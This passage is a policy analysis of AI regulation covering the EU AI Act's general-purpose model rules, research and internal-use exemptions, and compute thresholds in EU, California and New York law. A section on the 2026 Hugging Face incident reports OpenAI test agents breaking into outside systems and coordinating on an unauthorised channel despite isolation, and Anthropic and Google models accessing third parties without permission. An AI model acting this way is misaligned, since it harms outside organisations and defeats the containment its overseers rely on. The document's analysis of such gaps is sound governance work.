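| Council position, December 2022 | adapted high-risk requirements if the system might have high-risk uses, unless the instructions excluded all such uses in good faith |
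| Parliament position, June 2023 | duties for every "foundation model", whatever its use |
| Final Act, 2024 | documentation and copyright duties for most general-purpose models, and risk duties for the most capable |

Companies that sold general-purpose models wanted the duties to fall on whoever used the models in risky ways. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Supporters of duties on developers, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, replied that a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. The developer is also the only company that can examine how it trained the model. These are good reasons to make developers test and document their models, but weaker reasons to hold them responsible for uses they could not foresee.

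ChatGPT appeared a few days before the Council adopted its position in December 2022. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024) write in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* that its rapid uptake surprised European policymakers and led to significant changes in the Act. They also describe lobbying by large technology companies, the German open-source non-profit LAION, and President Macron of France, who wanted exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. After three days of negotiations, a deal on 9 December kept binding rules but applied the strictest ones to relatively few models.

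The final Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, so a model can qualify without an intended purpose. Its provider must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. Some models have "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Their providers must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold.

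Duties for models and systems can therefore fall on different companies, as the law firm CMS explains in its guide *General-purpose AI models*. In the CV example, the start-up still has the high-risk duties, but the developer must now give it the information it needs about the model.

This largely solves the purpose problem in the EU, but the problem remains in laws that depend on what a developer says its product is for, such as US medical device rules and Colorado's exemption for general chatbots.

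### The line between a model and a system

Separate duties for models and systems require a way to tell them apart. The Act defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, but not an AI model in general. Its preamble explains only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

Sun and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the OECD. In 2019, the OECD treated a model as a representation of the system's environment. A 2022 diagram put the model where the system's entire operating logic had been, but the accompanying text still called it a representation. By 2024, the OECD was describing models in at least five ways, some of which conflict. The inconsistency matters more to the EU, which must decide which company owes which duty, than to the OECD, which deliberately leaves liability out of its definition.

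Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters plus architecture, which gives a fairly simple test for neural networks. The table applies this test to parts of a chatbot or agent.

| Component | Part of the model? |
|---|---|
| Trained parameters and architecture | yes |
| Adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained for a particular job | yes |
| Standing instructions that the developer writes for the model | no |
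| Database that the system searches for facts | no |
| Setting that controls how random the answers are | no |
| Filter that blocks dangerous requests | only in some cases, if it is itself trained |
| Memory store and tools for running code | no |

Suppose a developer gives an existing model a memory, internet access and a tool for running commands. The system may now be able to break into a computer, but if the model is defined by its parameters, it has not changed. Removing a hand-written filter that blocked requests to break into computers can also make the system more dangerous without changing the model. A law that required testing only when "the model" changed would miss both cases.

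The Act is somewhat broader than that, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to consider risks from the models' development and use, which should include the tools they connect to them. But a company could still argue that a failure occurred in the surrounding system rather than in the model. Clearview AI, which trained a face recogniser on up to three billion images, used a similar argument against privacy regulators, describing its algorithm as a neutral model separate from the database of facial data. The company continued operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute these outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case doesn't show how effective the argument is.

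A definition like this would help regulators assign duties between companies, but it would not determine when those duties begin. For a developer that builds both the model and the system and keeps them in-house, when the duties begin matters more than how they are divided.

### Harm without a decision about a person

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and shut down its computers, patients could die. Colorado's 2026 law would not apply because there would be no consequential decision, such as one about someone's application for a job, a loan or a flat. California's rules on automated decision-making would not apply either.

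The EU's high-risk list is broader, since it includes safety components of critical infrastructure. But those provisions cover software that a company intends to use as a safety component, not an outside agent that attacks the infrastructure. A hospital's own diagnostic software might be classed as high-risk without the same being true of an agent that attacks the hospital.

Loss of control, in which a system acts when nobody wanted it to, fits these laws even less well. A trigger based on decisions assumes that someone uses a system's output to decide something, or at least chose to let the system decide.

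Other laws still apply to a cyberattack. But criminal law on hacking generally requires intent, so it applies more readily to a criminal who uses a model than to a developer whose agents act against its wishes. A victim might sue the developer for negligence, but only after the damage. Neither kind of law normally requires a developer to show a regulator beforehand that it can contain its agents.

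Colorado's law is a consumer protection law, so leaving out frontier risk does not make it defective. But having such a law does not mean a state has dealt with that risk. A broader definition of AI would not help, since the law already covers the technology when someone uses it for a relevant decision. Lawmakers would need to add a separate trigger for dangerous capabilities or serious security failures.

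### Exemptions for research and testing

Product laws usually start to apply when a company sells or supplies something. The AI Act follows this pattern with two terms from EU product law. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use in the EU, to a customer or for the provider's own use.

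Three provisions protect earlier work:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that someone develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market or enters service.
- Article 3(63) excludes models from the definition of a general-purpose model while developers use them for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

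The first two exemptions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (Recital 25).

The exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. It also says the boundary between laboratory and real-world testing is often unclear.

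### Models that a company uses only in-house

A developer may use its best model for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to models used internally.

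The argument against applying the Act to a general-purpose model that a company keeps to itself is that the company has not placed it on the market in the ordinary sense. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that put AI *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing them on the market. Recital 97 also states that the duties for general-purpose models should begin once they are placed on the market.

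Pistillo finds the opposite reading more persuasive. It has three steps:

1. Staff can do little with a bare model, so the company builds it into a system with an interface, tools and permissions.
2. When staff in the EU start using that system, the company has put it into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.

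The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore limits the exception to models without systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

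Pistillo adds that the narrow reading is odd because it could exclude a model doing research in an AI company's Brussels office, but would cover a far less capable learning thermostat that the company installed there. The thermostat would fall within the Act's scope as a system in service, though with hardly any duties attached.

The broad reading seems closer to what lawmakers wanted for the most capable models, but its third step depends on a recital, which does not bind a court by itself. The reading also requires use in the EU, so a company could try to avoid the Act by letting only its American staff use the system. However, the Act also covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

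If a company finishes training a model in January, gives it to staff in the EU in February and sells it from August, its duties begin in February on the broad reading and in August on the narrow one, although the EU's voluntary code of practice also expects signatories to assess risks during development for models on their way to market. If the company never sells the model, the duties never begin on the narrow reading.

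Even on the broad reading, the company could claim the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo considers the exemption narrow because research must be the "sole purpose" of the model, and recital 25 distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction, treating work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific and scaling up production as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific, while using a large one to improve the company's next product would not.

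Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific, so size cannot determine whether a project is scientific research. Purpose is not a clear test either, because a general discovery about training may be used in a product the following year.

Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume AI kept in-house is out of scope. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI that helps build its successors, since this work often happens inside the company. The code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but it is still uncertain whether the Act covers the models most likely to do so.

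California's frontier law, SB 53, avoids much of this uncertainty. It expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models, as Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month and later let outside researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research investigate. The researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board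 that OpenAI had not authorised.

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

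OpenAI's technical report describes the model mainly responsible for the incident as an "internal-only research model prototype that was not intended for release". Both the prototype's status and what it was doing could put it outside the scope of the AI Act.

Anthropic and Google were affected as well as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies in a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

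### The Commission's inquiry

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after the OpenAI break-in. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before their release. It remains unclear which unreleased models the Act covers.

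OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin writes that the questions to developers of the most advanced models covered subjects including security, such as whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

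Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation of either company.

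The Commission would struggle to argue that the Act covered OpenAI's prototype itself, because the prototype was taking part in an evaluation and Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model enters service. Whether the research was scientific or product-oriented makes little difference at this stage. Article 2(6) might also exempt the prototype if its purpose was purely scientific, and recital 25 leaves product-oriented work outside the Act until the model enters service or reaches the market.

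Pistillo's broad reading does not solve this problem, because it covers models that staff have started to use but not models still being tested. The Commission would have a better case if OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using the prototype for work other than testing. The incident report's description of the prototype as "internal-only" does not rule this out.

The exception for real-world testing is also a poor fit. The agents reached real computers, but nobody had planned a trial outside the laboratory. The wording may well give a company that planned such a trial more duties than one that lost control of a test, which would be strange.

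A more promising argument rests on OpenAI's duties for models it already sells. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI's report says the prototype "primarily" drove the incident, which suggests other models took part. If one of them was on the EU market, or on its way there, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed and reduced the risks from that model's development and use. The Commission could also point to continuing weaknesses in OpenAI's precautions, which might help if OpenAI objected that the break-in happened before the enforcement powers began.

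Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Those who spoke to Euronews in October doubted that it does. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but on the narrow reading of its scope, the Act would not require a company whose unreleased prototype acted alone to do the same.

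### Which gaps a definition could close

Changing the definition of an AI system would not close any of these gaps. A narrower definition would exclude PID controllers but would not affect the prototype, which is an AI system under either version. The table lists changes that would help.

| Gap | What would close it |
|---|---|
| No intended purpose | separate duties for general-purpose models, which the EU now has |
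| Unclear line between model and system | a definition of "AI model" that specifies which components it includes |
| Harm without a decision about a person | a duty trigger for dangerous capabilities or serious security failures |
| Internal use | a rule that expressly includes it, as in SB 53 |
| Testing before release | containment and reporting duties that apply during development |

Better definitions could close the second gap and help with the fourth. Lawmakers could define "scientific research and development", for example, and clarify that staff use of a model counts as putting it into service. They could also delete Article 3(63)'s exclusion of prototypes, but this would achieve little on its own because Article 2(8) would still exempt testing. Closing the last gap requires changing that exemption.

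Imposing duties from the first training run would have drawbacks. They would cover university experiments and the work of safety researchers, who sometimes train models to misbehave so that they can study them. The duties could also lead companies to test less, which would be harmful if testing is how companies discover dangerous behaviour.

A limited duty would avoid much of this. The EU already requires laboratories to contain certain genetically modified micro-organisms, whether or not they intend to sell them. A similar rule for AI could require secure test environments and quick reporting of incidents, and postpone most documentation until release. It would have to apply only to models capable of serious harm, and developers would need to know before testing whether the rule covered their model.

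## Defining frontier models by training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so a law can impose duties based on that estimate long before anyone has tested or sold the model. The EU, California and New York all do this. A compute threshold also clearly excludes control software, such as a thermostat's, without requiring anyone to decide whether the software "infers" anything.

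### How to estimate training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token. It then needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C ≈ 6PD for large language models that use all their parameters for every token. C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

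- A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26, or about 19 times as many.
- A small neural network that learns to control a heating system, with 100,000 parameters and 100 million samples, needs about 6 × 10^5 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^13.
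- A hand-tuned PID controller needs none, because nobody trains it.

An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would train the heating controller in about a fifth of a second and the trillion-parameter model in about 12,000 years.

Training compute depends as much on the amount of training data as on the number of parameters. One model in the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train on 36 trillion tokens. Another has six times as many parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 operations, because its developer used 3.3 trillion tokens.

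A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, training an image generator for 200,000 chip-hours on chips running at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second takes about 10^23 operations.

### The EU's two thresholds

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the models below 10^23 in its sample, which universities and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

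This test is only an indicator. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23. The heating controller's training took less than a billionth of that, and it cannot generate language either.

The second threshold is in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus left this unchanged, as the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows. A provider can try to rebut the presumption:

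1. It estimates the total before the main training run. If the figure is above 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. With the notification, it can argue that the model will not match the most advanced models. It can support this with test results, or with forecasts if training is unfinished.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The provider has the extra duties in the meantime.

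The provider must supply the evidence, and it cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially. The standard for posing the risk rises as the best models improve, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations should have a better case now than in 2023. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

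Providers must count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100, unless it has made the data public. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a company could honestly report 9.5 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25.

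### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines an AI model in the OECD's terms, so a PID controller arguably qualifies. But the law's duties apply only to developers of "frontier models". According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these are models designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations.

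Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. The model's compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A frontier developer has additional duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (DLA Piper, 2025). The law's main duties are to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

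New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the Act also covered smaller models trained with the help of a frontier model if computing costs exceeded $5 million.

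Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that align the act with California's law and let the state's financial regulator write detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

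New York's amended RAISE Act keeps the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and uses California's $500 million revenue test to identify large developers. The amendments seem to have removed the separate provision for smaller models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

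The table applies the laws to the worked examples and to two real models, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

| Software | Training compute | EU: general-purpose | EU: presumed systemic risk | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller, tuned by hand | none | no | no | no |
| Learned heating controller | 6 × 10^13 | no | no | no |
| Language model, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | yes | no | no |
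| Mistral Large 2 | about 2.1 × 10^25 | yes | yes | no |
| Language model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10^26 | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI's Grok-3 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | yes | yes | yes |

### How many models the thresholds cover

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations and another 126 that might have been.

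Epoch AI also lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 floating-point operations to train. They come from 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, ByteDance, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models reached the same level. The list ends in mid-2025, and no complete public count for late 2026 seems to exist. Some of these models may not be on the EU market.

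Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is about 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI calls it speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

The number must have grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The largest companies have very likely passed the threshold, judging by their spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At 2024 prices, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's spending that quarter.

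*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and warns that this growth could strain regulators. The AI Office's safety unit has roughly 40 people, or about one for every four of those models.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for the method in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They rely on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way as training compute rises. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. None of these links is exact, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

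Supporters of compute thresholds defend them mainly on practical grounds. Companies plan large training runs and know in advance roughly how much compute they will use. A cloud provider can check how many chips a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer could avoid a threshold based on test scores by training a model to score badly, but for a given training method, using less compute to avoid a compute threshold also makes the model less capable.

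Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, excluding staff, so a student or small firm is unlikely to cross that threshold by accident. This protection weakens over time because the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

One proposal would use compute only as an "initial filter" that triggers notification, testing and a few precautions. Tests of the model's capabilities would then determine which safeguards it needs. The proposal compares this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. That threshold helps regulators decide which platforms to examine, although crossing it does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

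### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concludes that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then led the research lab of the model developer Cohere, points out that none of the policies included a reason for using 10^25 or 10^26 instead of some other number. Researchers are also poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, so it is hard to tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Models far below the thresholds already produce toxic text and leak private data.

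Much of the essay concerns small models that beat large ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the 6 × P × D rule, Llama-3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, so the example still supports Hooker's argument, but less strongly.

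Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about the purpose of a threshold. A filter can tolerate some false alarms, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to submit a notification and do some testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even if some large models are poor. This answers the objection about Falcon, which was never a frontier model. It is less helpful for dangerous models below the threshold, which a filter would miss.

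### What the operation count misses

Suppose that better data and training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations today could be matched with 10^25 next year and 3.3 × 10^24 the year after. The last model would be as capable as the first but would not be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which often preserves much of the large model's ability. Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates 1 trillion tokens of training text. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 in total. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10^23. The Commission's rules count both amounts, so the small model's total is about 2.2 × 10^24. They do not count the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used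 to train the large model.

If one company makes both models, the gap may be narrower than this suggests. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's life, and cites distillation as one reason for this broad view. A different company that distils the model could argue much more convincingly that its own model is below the threshold. New York's original provision on smaller models addressed this problem, but it appears to have been removed, which would leave both states' laws with the same gap.

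Developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, which has them attempt many problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in large models. That advice now looks dated, because reinforcement learning is central to models that reason at length before answering.

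The EU and California both count the compute used for reinforcement learning. A model whose main training run took 9 × 10^24 operations would therefore cross the EU threshold if reinforcement learning added 1.5 × 10^24. But the developer may not know beforehand how much compute reinforcement learning will use. The laws also give all training operations the same weight, although one spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model's mathematics or hacking far more than one spent on reading web pages.

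**Compute spent when the model runs.** A 500-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, slightly more than training the heating controller took. If the user lets the model make 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, the total rises 10,000-fold, but the model's training compute stays the same. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. That is a large gain if someone can check the answers, as a hacker can by seeing whether an attack works.

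Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%. The threshold therefore exempts thousands of small firms from a provider's obligations, but it would also exempt a firm that fine-tuned an openly available model to write malicious code.

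Lawmakers could close the distillation gap by counting the large model's training operations towards the small model's total, though the small model's developer might not know the figure. No count of training operations can include what users do with a model after it is trained, so that gap is harder to close.

### How well compute tracks capability now

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so in 2025 Epoch AI filled gaps in its list of models by estimating compute from scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some errors were larger. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 10^24.

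An average error of 2.2 is small compared with the tenfold difference between the EU and American thresholds, so compute and capability were closely related for these models. But Epoch AI limited the comparison to models that used compute about as efficiently as the Llama-3 family or better. It also did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because their scores depend partly on how much computation they use while answering. Regulators most need to know whether the relationship holds for these reasoning models.

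There seems to be no comparable measurement from 2026, only indirect evidence. In November, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Raw operation counts therefore understate how quickly companies can put more agents to work. In October, it found that the best openly available model was as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. If other developers can catch up that quickly, a high compute threshold may delay the spread of dangerous capabilities to unregulated models by less than a year, though the comparison does not show how much compute the open model took.

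The largest developers still spend heavily on compute, so a compute threshold probably identifies the companies at the frontier quite well. It is much less reliable for finding every model that can do what frontier models did a year ago.

### Whether to raise or lower the thresholds

The Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can do so without a new act of Parliament. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

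*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported, citing an internal note, that the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions.

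Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would exclude most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, including Mistral's. Whether that is desirable depends on the threshold's purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. If the aim is to cover any model that could help someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms allow such models to be trained with less compute. It should then rise only if society becomes better at coping with these models, or if they prove less dangerous than expected.

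Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures. If developers released 200 models in a year and the law covered the top 5%, regulators would have ten to examine, which would keep their workload manageable. But a model with dangerous capabilities could drop out of the top 5% merely because larger ones had appeared, so the method suits the Act's comparative definition better than a definition based on a fixed level of danger.

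CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to the whole approach because a single-number threshold departs from the technology-neutral way the rest of the Act defines AI. It does, and that is also why it clearly excludes the heating controller, but somebody has to keep the number up to date.

### Regulating the developer instead

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, considered the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order a plausible first draft when the aim was only to make a few large companies talk to the government. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argues that compute thresholds would probably be ineffective for regulation that imposes real costs. Reasoning models make them less effective, and training spread across many sites might too.

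In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that regulation apply to the companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than to individual models. The rules would cover a company based on a feature of the company itself, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. The company would then have duties concerning how it manages risk across all its work.

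This would deal with several of the problems above. If a covered company distilled a model, added reinforcement learning or let a model reason for longer, it would still have the same duties. The approach also suits models that a company never releases, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in, because the duties don't depend on whether a particular model has reached the market.

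California and New York have adopted part of the idea with their $500 million revenue test, but a company must also have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Revenue is a weaker test than spending for this purpose. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and spent it on training before selling anything would be a frontier developer in California, but the additional duties would not apply until its revenue exceeded $500 million.

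A spending test would also have gaps. It would miss a small company that distilled a frontier model or fine-tuned an open one. Compute thresholds are also weakest in these cases. A large company might move risky work to a separate firm, so the law would need affiliate rules like California's. And as computing gets cheaper, a company could match today's frontier models while staying below the spending threshold.

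The test could also cover companies whose work is unrelated to frontier risk. A carmaker might spend more than $1 billion a year on driver-assistance software, and a streaming service might spend heavily on recommendations. To exclude them, lawmakers would have to specify what counts as AI research. If they reused the OECD definition, a large heating manufacturer might have to count the wages of engineers who tune its PID controllers. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting only spending on general-purpose models, or by combining the spending test with a low compute threshold. Even a threshold of 10^23 operations would exclude every heating controller and nearly all driving software.

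## Defining advanced AI by capability or autonomy

Lawmakers use training compute because it roughly predicts what a model can do. A capability threshold instead triggers legal duties when tests show that a model can do certain things. Lawmakers could also base duties on autonomy, meaning how far a system can act without a human, but the laws that already mention autonomy define it so loosely that a thermostat easily meets the definition.

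### Turning a dangerous ability into a legal threshold

A law that imposes extra duties on any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help has to describe that ability precisely. "Can break into a network" would be too broad, because it would cover a short program that tries common passwords on a neglected network. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, is more specific. Its "critical" level for cybersecurity includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention.

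The next step is to choose a test. An evaluator might build 40 imitation company networks, each taking a professional about 20 hours to break into. The rules need to specify the model's tools and number of attempts. They should also require testing a version of the model that does not refuse the task, since a model that refuses may still be able to do it.

Then someone has to set the pass mark. If it is 20%, a model crosses the threshold by breaking into eight of the 40 networks. With so few networks, luck matters a good deal. A model with a true success rate of 15% would reach eight about 24% of the time, and one with a rate of 25% would fall short about 18% of the time. The number of attempts matters even more, since a model that rarely succeeds on one try can be likely to succeed at least once in many.

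Regulators could run the test themselves, leave it to the developer or use an outside body. The developer knows the model best but has an interest in the result. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft, defines "independent verification organizations" and would formally establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The draft also defines "material modification", which could help determine when a developer must retest a changed model.

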